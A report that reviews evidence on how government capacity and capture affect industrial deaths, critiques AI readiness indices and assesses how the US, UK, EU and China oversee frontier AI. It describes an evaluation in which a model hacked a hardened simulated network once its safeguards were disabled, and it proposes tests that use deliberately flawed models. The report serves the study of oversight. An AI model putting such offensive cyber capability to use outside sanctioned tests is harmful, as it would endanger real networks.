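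From 2005, some Chinese provinces passed "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials whose area missed its safety target. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86 percent at politically connected companies and by 30 percent at the others, and the gap between them almost disappeared. Provinces did not adopt the rules at random, but Fisman and Wang found the same pattern after allowing for each province's trend.

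The model also implies that connected companies should lose their extra profits once inspectors start to visit, but the data were too noisy to show whether they did. Connected companies received fewer pollution fines after the rules came in. They may have switched from using their influence to avoid safety rules to using it to avoid environmental ones.

The promotion rules also gave officials a reason to hide deaths. In later work on the national programme of "death ceilings" behind these rules, Fisman and Wang judged that officials had very likely manipulated death reports to stay below their limits, according to the American Economic Association. Some of the 86 percent fall may therefore be concealment, especially since a company run by a former mayor is well placed to help hide deaths. Concealment casts much less doubt on the basic gap between connected and unconnected companies, because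 if connected companies find it easier to hide deaths, the true gap is wider than the recorded one. The gap also appears in accidents that killed at least three people, which were more than three times as likely at connected companies.

### Who supervises the coal mines

*Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) uses changes in who supervised coal mine safety in China. In March 1998, the central government handed its key state coal mines, which were losing money, to the provinces. The provinces received the taxes from the mines and took over supervising their safety. In February 2001, the central government took safety supervision back. The paper compares death rates in 22 provinces between 1995 and 2005.

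Jia and Nie argue that a provincial official who gains from a mine's output has a reason to let it use dangerous methods, and can share in the savings through bribes. Before a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan County in 2001, the county head had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes. Such deals are illegal, so both sides have to trust each other. Jia and Nie reasoned that this trust comes more easily when the vice-governor responsible for safety was born in the province.

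Deaths averaged about 2.5 per million tons of coal over the whole period, and the rate was higher by about half that average while the provinces were in charge. This comparison is weak by itself because the handover affected every province at once. Mines that were already losing money may have cut safety spending no matter who supervised them.

Comparing provinces with each other during the same years avoids that problem. Between 1998 and 2000, provinces with a locally born safety vice-governor had about four more deaths per million tons than the others, a difference larger than the average rate of 3.3 in those years. A vice-governor's birthplace made no difference before 1998 or after 2001. A rival explanation would have to account for why the effect appeared only under provincial supervision.

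The estimates are still imprecise. The decentralised period provides only 66 yearly observations, three for each province, and one province had an extraordinarily high death rate in 1998. The birthplace result held when Jia and Nie excluded that figure, but it was significant only at about the 10 percent level when they allowed for correlation between observations from the same province. Their incomplete data on the number of accidents pointed the same way but were inconclusive. In the published abstract, Jia and Nie (2017) write that decentralisation "is correlated with" higher death rates, which is more cautious than the draft's wording.

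Neither Chinese study measures how effective the government was overall. The same national government ruled throughout, and mine deaths changed with who supervised a mine, whom that person knew and what promotion depended on.

### Mines in America and courts in Argentina

Influence over inspectors also seems to lead to deaths in the United States, which scores well for government effectiveness. Shcherbakova (2021), in *Mining for Favors*, studied American mining companies that lobby on safety law. Companies in trouble with inspectors have the most reason to lobby, so the raw figures can't show whether lobbying works. Companies that lobby have 15.7 inspections a quarter, against 9.9 for the rest, and they receive more citations at each inspection and larger fines.

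Shcherbakova's instrument was whether a member of Congress from the company's state sat on one of the two committees that oversee workplace safety. Companies with such a representative were more likely to lobby on mine safety, while representation on most unrelated committees made no difference. With this correction, lobbying cut the penalties companies owed by about 30 percent and raised their death rates by 40 percent. Companies benefited most when they contested their fines before judges who are supposed to be independent of politics.

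The estimate deserves some caution. A seat on the committee raised the chance of lobbying by only 2.1 percentage points, from an average of 14.5 percent, so the result depends on a small group of companies. The averages also imply fewer than a hundred deaths in the sample. And a member of Congress might help a local mine without being lobbied, which would violate the requirement that the instrument affect the outcome only through lobbying. Shcherbakova argues, however, that members contact regulators only when companies ask them to.

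Courts can change behaviour where inspectors are weak. *When Justice Meets Safety* (González, Szyszko and Jouliá, 2026) exam ​ines a September 2004 ruling in which Argentina's Supreme Court let injured workers sue their employers for full damages. After the ruling, workplace accidents fell by 16 to 27 percent relative to commuting accidents, which employers can do little to prevent.

Under-reporting by employers would make González and colleagues' estimate too large, not too small as they suggest. If employers hid more accidents after the ruling because each one could now lead to a lawsuit, recorded accidents would fall even if the workplace were no safer. Injured workers have to report an accident to get treatment and compensation, which limits this problem somewhat. The comparison also requires the two kinds of accident to have followed similar trends before 2004. The trends were reasonably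 similar for the country as a whole, but they already differed in the provinces with fewer accidents. The direction of the result is believable, but its size is less certain.

A recent paper, *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*, uses a stronger design to answer a narrower question. It reports a field experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms, some of which received encouragement for managers and workers to cooperate on safety. Training increased, and accidents became rarer and less severe. Because the experimenters controlled who received the encouragement, income and politics are unlikely to explain the difference. The experiment shows that firms can become safer with help, but it doesn't show that better government makes them safer. The studies of aviation and nuclear governance from 2025 and 2026 address that wider question but still rely on correlations.

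### From workplace deaths to rare catastrophes

Together, these studies make it very likely that the way a state supervises ordinary industry affects how many workers die. They come from three countries, use different methods, and mostly have different weaknesses. They don't reliably show how large the effect is, and they provide little evidence on whether a higher national score for government effectiveness would save lives.

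There is reason to expect the same mechanism in rarer and larger accidents. The effect of political connections in China appeared in accidents that killed three or more people as well as in single deaths. Official inquiries have also blamed regulatory capture for much larger disasters, including Fukushima. But because these inquiries start from a disaster, they cannot show how many regulators were captured without a disaster following.

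The extrapolation is doubtful because much of the safety in these studies came from learning after accidents. Politically connected Chinese companies lost their protection when workers died. Gowrisankaran and colleagues (2015) found that American coal mines became safer after a disaster elsewhere in their state. Accident rates in the second year were 18 to 80 percent lower, but productivity fell by 11 percent. An industry that has a catastrophe once a century gets almost no chances to learn this way, and the first may come too late.

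Incentives based on results fail for the same reason. The average province in Jia and Nie's data had about 30 coal mine deaths a year, so a promotion rule could reward or punish an official every year. But at the historical rate of one core meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, an official who oversees 25 reactors for five years has about a 3 percent chance of seeing one. Making the reactors twice as safe would lower that to about 1.5 percent, a difference too small to base a promotion on or for an ambitious person to notice. By the 3/n rule, even decades of results would not show whether the official had done well.

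A government can instead reward officials for preventing smaller failures, such as overdue repairs or faulty alarms, and researchers can study those too. What they can infer about catastrophes then depends on how often small failures lead to large ones. If better oversight cuts small failures by 40 percent, but only half of the routes to a catastrophe begin with one, the risk of catastrophe falls by 20 percent. Engineers have some idea of that share for a mature technology, but for a new one their estimate may be little more than a guess.

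Some disasters are rare in any one town but affect thousands of buildings or firms at once, which gives researchers many comparisons. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, reports the view that corruption worsened building standards in Turkey before the earthquakes of February 2023. That argument rests on one case, but researchers could test it by comparing similar buildings on similar ground that different authorities had approved. A reactor accident or an engineered pandemic does not offer such comparisons, so claims that institutions affect those risks have to rest mainly on evidence about the steps that precede such events.

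## Measuring whether a government is ready for advanced AI

Organisations that score governments for AI readiness mostly measure how well a country can build and use AI. This overlaps with the ability to oversee AI, because both require engineers and money, but a ministry can use many chatbots without employing anyone who could tell whether a new model is dangerous.

### What the readiness indices reward

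The broadest index is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. For the latest edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars. The index used to measure how ready a government was to use AI in public services. It now measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, so it also covers private industry and protection against harm.

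| Pillar | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | A national AI policy, resources for it and international cooperation | 10% |
| AI infrastructure | Computing power, networks and data | 25% |
| Governance | Principles for AI, the government's own practices and the conditions for regulatory compliance | 15% |
| Public sector adoption | Trying out AI in government, and online services | 15% |
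| Development and diffusion | The AI industry, research and skills | 25% |
| Resilience | Managing the side effects of AI and watching for new risks to safety and security | 10% |

The weights are an inference from the published scores, but probably a correct one. They reproduce the order of the top 20 countries, and for Kazakhstan they give

0.10 × 88.00 + 0.25 × 53.88 + 0.15 × 64.63 + 0.15 × 73.59 + 0.25 × 39.85 + 0.10 × 37.38 = 56.70

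which is the total in The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness*.

Infrastructure, public sector adoption, and development and diffusion together make up 65 percent of the score. Only governance and resilience, which together make up 25 percent, have much to do with oversight, and both also measure other things. Resilience, for example, includes the economic and environmental effects of AI.

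The United States comes first, followed by France and the United Kingdom. With these weights, the United States scores about 88 and France about 81. The whole lead comes from two pillars, "infrastructure" and "development and diffusion", where the United States scores 8.9 points more than France in total. On the other four pillars combined, France is 1.3 points ahead.

Some of the scores seem to reflect how many documents a government has published. Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom get 100 for policy capacity, while Switzerland gets 39. Serbia's government is unlikely to be that much better than Switzerland's at making and carrying out policy. It has probably published more of the plans that the index counts.

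The International Monetary Fund developed its AI Preparedness Index as part of a study of how AI would affect jobs. The index covers 174 economies and gives equal weight to digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. Singapore, Denmark and the United States had the highest scores when the Fund published it in 2024. The regulation component mainly concerns whether laws suit digital business and whether the state can enforce them. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) describes how indicators are chosen and weighted in this index and its main alternatives.

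The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published the OECD.AI Index in February (OECD, 2026). It combines the OECD's 28 AI-specific indicators under five headings. Three are about building and using AI: research and development, the wider conditions for AI, and skills and jobs. The other two are governance and policy, which is the closest to oversight, and international cooperation, which includes following international AI standards.

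In their OECD chapter on Estonia, Russo, Mollins and Rispal explain that the index averages subcomponents scored from 0 to 1. Estonia scores close to the OECD average. In a similar chapter on Slovenia, Russo and colleagues report a score below the average, with very low figures for AI patents, domestic AI models and venture capital. None of these shortages makes Slovenia less safe, and if anything, a country that develops few models itself has less to oversee.

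The OECD does not intend its index as a ranking or a measure of overall AI readiness, so criticising it for failing as either would be unfair. The index covers only OECD members, which leaves out China.

Small differences in these indices mean little. Oxford Insights released its latest edition in December 2025 with incorrect scores and replaced it in January. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the December figures, which put China 6th, South Korea 8th and the Philippines 49th. The corrected edition puts them 8th, 5th and 43rd. The correction raised the Philippines' total from 57.76 to about 60.5, a bigger difference than the two points between the United Kingdom in 3rd place and Australia in 9th.

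Comparisons over time are less reliable. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th, but the 2024 edition measured something different and gave equal weight to three pillars, according to *Data Critique*, a web page hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is even higher, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI.

### The United States without its AI industry

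The overall scores can be recalculated from the published pillar scores without counting computers and companies. The middle column below weights governance and resilience 60 to 40, their original proportions. The last column uses governance alone.

| Country | Rank on all six pillars | Governance and resilience | Governance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 14th | 27th |
| United Kingdom | 3rd | 3rd | 7th |
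| South Korea | 5th | 4th | 11th |
| China | 8th | 6th | 10th |

The other three countries move by a few places, but the United States falls much further. On governance alone it ranks behind Malta, Vietnam and Ukraine. Its 14th place is approximate, since less than a point separates Poland in 12th from Italy in 17th, but no reasonable weighting of the two pillars would put it back near the top.

Fourteen of the 26 countries ahead of the United States on governance belong to the European Union. Their scores probably benefit from the EU's AI Act, while the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Malta's higher score doesn't show that it could oversee a leading AI developer better than the United States could, because Malta hosts no such company and its regulators are untested in that role.

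The resilience pillar is no easier to interpret. Kenya ranks 18th in the world on it, ahead of Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden. It is also the only Sub-Saharan African country in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Iida and colleagues found that 13 countries in the region had promised in their strategies to monitor AI risks, but only four had set out in detail how they would assess them.

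Oxford Insights lets anyone download the full dataset, so a researcher could use only the indicators that concern safety oversight instead of whole pillars. It would be best to choose them before looking at the scores, because with 69 indicators it is easy to find a selection that favours almost any country.

### Scoring the rules themselves

An index built around governance avoids some of these problems. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) compares how 40 countries govern AI, using 43 indicators and evidence that includes policy documents. The framework proposed in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) shows more fully how it arrived at each score. It compares China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

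They assess everything a government has officially adopted on AI, including laws, funding programmes and voluntary guidance, because the best-known document may be misleading. A law can create a duty that has no practical effect until later rules fill in the details, and companies may face no penalty for ignoring detailed guidance.

The criteria cover whether the policies deal with serious AI risks, whether the responsible institutions could carry them out, how much of an AI system's life cycle the policies apply to, and what protection they give people the system affects. Prabhakar and colleagues assess public benefit and innovation separately. For each item they use "ordered anchors", written descriptions of what earns each score. A hypothetical scale for incident reporting might run from no mention, through a voluntary request, to a legal duty with a deadline. Each score refers to the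 provision that justifies it, so a critic can look up the clause and dispute how it was scored.

The framework also gives a country no points for its computing power, economy or AI workforce. Prabhakar and colleagues describe these as background, since they affect what a government can realistically do. For anyone interested in safety, leaving them out of the score is the main improvement on the readiness indices. Under Oxford Insights' method, a new data centre raises a country's score even if nobody inspects what runs in it.

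Every assessment also has a cut-off date and a list of the documents it includes. That matters because AI policy changes quickly. In January 2025 the United States revoked an executive order that had directed federal action on AI safety and security, so an assessment from 2024 would count a policy that no longer exists. The European Union has since revised the timetable for several of its rules on high-risk systems.

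The framework still measures policy on paper, as Prabhakar and colleagues make clear. This can miss a lot. In ICAO's aviation audits, states do far better on their laws than on resolving safety problems. The same gap seems likely in AI. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that most countries have bodies to oversee or advise on the government's own use of AI, but that these bodies mostly give guidance and do little enforcement. The United States and Germany did not take part in that survey.

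Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. If Japanese companies generally follow official guidance, the law could work better than a stricter one that nobody enforces, but an assessment based only on the law's text might mark it down for lacking penalties. Assessors would need evidence of how companies behave to know how well it works.

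### Recorded failures as an outcome

A readiness score would be more convincing if countries with higher scores had fewer AI failures. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) tested something close to this in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. It measured state capacity with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which scores digital public services from 0 to 1. It then checked whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and controversies, contained any incident for that country in the following year. The analysis used 80 observations, compared each country with itself over time, and allowed for a steady yearly trend.

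More digital public services were associated with a lower chance of a recorded incident. The coefficient was −1.004 (standard error 0.498), so a 0.1 rise in the index was associated with a chance about 10 percentage points lower. With only ten countries, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from about 21 points lower to 1 point higher, so the result narrowly misses significance at the 5 percent level.

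A second version of the test reached that standard, with a rise of 0.1 roughly halving the odds of a recorded incident. But it used only six countries, because the other four either had an incident every year or never had one. Incidents per million people showed no clear link with digital services. This last test apparently includes years without any incident, since it has the same 80 observations as the first, although Niu presents it as a test of what happens once an incident has become visible.

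Niu's explanation comes from imperial China. Emperors had the final say, but they depended on chancellors and other officials who decided which reports reached them. Niu argues that digital administration, and increasingly AI, now plays a similar role by sorting complaints, summarising files and drafting decisions. A capable administration can then absorb a failure without the public noticing, so a system with fewer visible failures is not necessarily safer.

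Alternatively, capable administrations may have fewer failures because they catch problems early. Niu accepts that the data can't rule this out, and some invented figures show why.

| | AI failures a year | Chance that each becomes public | Chance of at least one recorded incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| Half as many failures | 5 | 10% | 41% |
| Failures half as visible | 10 | 5% | 40% |

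The first figure in the last column is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, and the others are calculated the same way. A government that prevents half its failures and one that hides half of them would look almost the same in the database. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the fall in recorded incidents, but it would not show whether the government had prevented failures or hidden them.

To support the pessimistic reading, Niu cites two scandals. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove the debts wrong. In the Netherlands, rigid enforcement and weak safeguards led to systematic errors in childcare benefits. Both countries score very high for digital government, yet in both the harm built up for a long time before attracting much attention. These cases show that a capable state can be slow to notice its own failures, but not how often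 this happens, because a similar fault that a government quietly found and fixed would not have become a scandal.

The sample is also weaker than 80 observations suggest, because the United Nations publishes its index every two years, so the data contain only about 40 separate measurements of digital services. AI incidents have probably not followed a steady trend either. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* gives a monthly average of 92 incidents and hazards reported in the media in 2022 and 324 in 2025. If digital services happened to grow slowly in the years when incidents jumped, the two would seem linked even if neither affected the other.

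The direction of the recording error is unclear. Richer states counted their COVID-19 deaths more fully, but the AI Incident Database depends on journalists and other outsiders. They may find more incidents in a country with a free press, or fewer in one whose agencies handle complaints privately.

In another of Niu's results, countries' share of workers with AI skills tended to rise as their scores for education and skills rose, though this result also fell short of the usual standard. A readiness index would count both changes as progress, and they may well be, but they also mean the government has more AI to oversee.

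### What a valid measure would need

None of these indices has been shown to measure safety oversight. To test whether one does, researchers first need to choose an outcome that its score should predict. Counts of public incidents are a poor choice unless researchers can estimate how many incidents stay hidden.

One way to do that is to compare two independent lists. Suppose that journalists record 40 AI failures in a country, companies report 50 to a regulator, and 10 appear on both lists. The journalists found 10 of the 50 on the companies' list, or a fifth. If they also found a fifth of all failures, the total is about

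40 × 50 / 10 = 200

Researchers can estimate how many AI incidents a country has had, including unreported ones, from the overlap between two lists of incidents, much as ecologists estimate fish populations from the overlap between two catches. The estimate will be too low if both lists favour the same dramatic cases, which seems likely, but it would still help distinguish countries that have few incidents from those that report few. Researchers also need to know how much people use AI in each country. Aviation accidents are counted per million departures, but without a similar rate for AI, the rise in reported incidents could mean that AI became more dangerous or simply that people used it more.

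The measure should also include a direct test of what an agency's staff can do. Outside researchers could give the staff 12 AI models, six of them with a hidden dangerous flaw, and ask them to pick out the six. Staff who guessed would find all six once in 924 attempts, and at least five about 4 percent of the time. The test needs sound models because otherwise an agency could pass by calling every model dangerous.

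Testing an agency on a dozen deliberately flawed models would therefore reveal more about its skill than decades without a catastrophe. But the test covers only flaws that the researchers already know how to create, and an agency that finds a flaw may have no power to stop a company from releasing the model.

Finally, most countries do not develop the most capable AI. Stanford University counted 50 notable AI models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, which ranked third (The Korea Times, 2026). An index that treats 195 governments alike therefore mostly measures governments with the least influence over how developers build advanced AI. A weak agency in Washington or Beijing matters much more to the rest of the world than a low score for Slovenia.

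There are too few host countries for correlations to be useful, so researchers would have to examine the agencies one by one, as ICAO's auditors do. Iida and colleagues distinguish "model makers" from "model takers", and it would make sense to assess the two groups differently. A host government must be able to examine a model before its release and block the release if necessary. Most other governments must be able to notice when an imported model causes harm, restrict its use at home and get the foreign developer to fix it.

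## What governments have been able to do about advanced AI

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI models, the European Union has the most far-reaching law on them, and Britain runs the best-known government institute for testing them. Nobody audits these four governments' oversight of AI as ICAO audits the oversight of aviation, but ICAO's eight elements can be grouped into four questions:

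- Is there law? (legislation and regulations)
- Is there an agency with money and skilled staff? (agency, qualified staff and guidance)
- Can it inspect? (licensing and surveillance)
- Can it make developers correct faults? (resolution of safety problems)

This reference applies the elements to AI as an illustration, and ICAO was not involved. The answers below are judgments based on public evidence up to early December 2026, without the visits that aviation auditors make.

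### The law on the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document their models, and have extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which are mostly the most capable ones. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

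China has no general AI law but regulates particular services in detail. Since 2023, a company offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, many about political content, discrimination or privacy. A model that meets the standard could still be able to break into a computer network.

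Britain has no law on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a minister's answer that regulators should deal with most AI where people use it. A medical regulator would therefore deal with a diagnostic tool, but nobody licenses the model it runs on. Another minister's answer, on Westminster Brief, mentions new powers to bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content. In October 2026 the government began to consider how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

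The main US federal instrument is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to design a scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for 30 days before release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that Trump had pulled an earlier version over concerns about American competitiveness. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing Voluntary Federal Access to Frontier AI Models*, the scheme is voluntary and the order expressly bars any compulsory licence. Some states have gone further, including California, which has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety plans and report critical incidents.

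Congress has not yet decided what powers the federal government should have over advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares the three main proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

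President Trump has moved faster than Congress. In September 2026 he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but the administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. In October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, and by early November the White House had formally established it and commissioned a report on AI risks, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A task force can coordinate agencies, but it cannot give them powers that Congress has withheld, and the next president can abolish it.

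### Money and skilled staff

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year until 2029/30. With inflation at 2 percent, the 2029/30 budget would buy about 16 percent less than the 2025/26 budget. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's latest annual report.

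Most of the institute's job offers pay between £65,000 and £145,000, according to an advert reposted on Jobs Radar. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has attracted top technical people even though companies pay more.

Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has since changed its name again. Published comparisons of the two budgets give different ratios but are compatible. ABC News puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and puts British funding at almost six times as much. At $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is eight times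 $10 million, and £66 million is 5.9 times $15 million.

Salary limits probably don't explain the gap, because ordinary US federal salaries go up to about $195,000, close to the top of the British range. The institute has more money and more than three times the staff.

The American centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

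The arrangement leaves the centre very little of what Fukuyama calls autonomy, though some people think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Its technical staff are reputedly among the best in Washington, and Fukuyama argues that such officials do better work with fewer orders. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. That would make the centre harder to sideline, and the bill would also raise its funding to $20 million.

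These budgets understate American capacity because the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of AI models under the June order, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The NSA's spending on these tests is not public.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025 by the Commission's count. They included lawyers and economists, and the office also promotes European AI, so the number who could test a leading model is much smaller.

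China's nearest equivalent to the UK institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which formed in early 2025 as a network of existing universities and research institutes. The legal powers belong to the Cyberspace Administration instead. Neither body's spending or staffing on AI safety is public. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews institutions in the United States, China and France and finds that English-language sources cover Chinese finance and implementation unevenly. It treats a capacity as unresolved, not absent, when it finds no evidence of one, which is a sensible rule for an audit like this one.

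### Testing GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results of the UK institute's hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. The institute had planted a weak point in its earlier networks for models to find, but not in this one. It worked with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber agency, reviewed the design.

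OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol's failures make the test more informative because they show that the network could keep out a fairly advanced model. If every run had the same independent chance of success, 12 successes in 12 runs would imply a chance of at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

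The test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result is still strong evidence that a government body can test a frontier model for at least one dangerous ability.

This is weaker evidence that inspectors would catch something a developer had missed, since OpenAI had given the model its "Critical" cyber rating at launch. The companies' own documents are better evidence on that question. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute but none by the American centre. The centre may have found some and reported them privately. Its voluntary agreements with developers cover cyber, biological and chemical risks,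 according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), but outsiders can no longer judge the results.

The institute could not have delayed the launch. It tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released the model within days, and the public learned the results about two weeks later. An aviation authority, by contrast, would normally finish its checks before an aircraft carried passengers. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to warn organisations about what the models could do, and such warnings help defenders.

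AI tests also go out of date much faster than ICAO's audit questions. In April 2026 a model completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By November two models could beat a hardened network at the first opportunity, although the institute's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold for much longer. If a test takes five months to build, an inspectorate has to start building its replacement before using it.

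Parliament and the public can check only part of this work. The government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute took almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting.

The EU, unlike Britain, has a legal right to test models, but it is not publicly known whether the EU's AI Office could run something like Zero Energy. In China, before registering a model, companies have to show that it refuses at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. This is a real check before release, but it mainly covers what a chatbot will write.

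### Making a developer act

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it disabled both models, according to a University of Surrey press release. A speaker in a House of Lords debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said the company had less than 90 minutes' notice.

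Fable 5 returned on 1 July with nationality checks, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations, according to SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and later agreed to its wider release.

The United States can therefore stop a leading model within hours, which none of the other three governments has shown it can do. But the order restricted foreigners' access without requiring Anthropic to correct anything. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones, an American criminal could have kept using the models. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier, with little influence on the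 decision. ICAO's eighth element requires a process for resolving safety problems, and a contest for the president's attention does not appear to meet that requirement.

The British approach is close to the opposite. The institute suggests changes to a model's safeguards, and companies often make them but can refuse. This works best when a company wants to avoid the harm. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The institute concentrates on security risks, so this may reflect its remit more than its skill, but it also had no power to stop the images.

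European regulators have made an AI developer change its product. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, acting under privacy law, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month, then restored it with clearer privacy information and age checks. The European Commission's newer powers over general-purpose models have been in force only since August, and no comparable case has tested them.

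China's regulator reported in June 2025 that, by its own count, it had dealt with more than 3,500 rule-breaking AI products in the first stage of a single campaign. The campaign targeted problems such as unregistered services and face-swapping tools. It shows that the state can make companies act, but not whether the state would act against a dangerous ability that officials valued.

### Slow execution in Europe and smuggled chips

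EU member states had to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Later that year, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The postponement became law as Regulation 2026/1744 (Prabhakar et al.).

The delays matter less for advanced AI than for people whom a faulty system has turned down for a job, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models without relying on national authorities. The delays aren't clear evidence of low capacity, since waiting for workable standards may be sensible and industry had also lobbied for more time. In an aviation audit, though, a rule that does not yet apply would earn no credit, whatever the reason.

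The ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China tests how well the American government can carry out its policies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce Department agency, enforces the ban. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At roughly $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $4.2 billion, about 22 times the $191 million that the bureau received in 2025 to police all exports.

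Because the estimate's range is so wide, the bureau doesn't know how many chips get through and can't tell whether more seizures mean better enforcement or more smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believes computers with the company's chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and the Justice Department had no evidence that it had not.

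Some of the weakness comes from policy. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip that the controls had blocked. The bureau is also in a difficult position because it belongs to a department that promotes business. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* groups it with agencies that both help American firms compete abroad and protect national security. Japan's old nuclear regulator had a similar conflict, though chip controls have strong support from security officials.

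### Sharing a warning

Governments had a chance to test their coordination when AI models found flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages secure. On 5 December 2026, after telling the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They did not name the algorithms or give details, but said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

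By then governments had begun to respond. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to the newer standards faster. The United States also briefed Britain's NCSC, which confirmed that the discovery was genuine and said it saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

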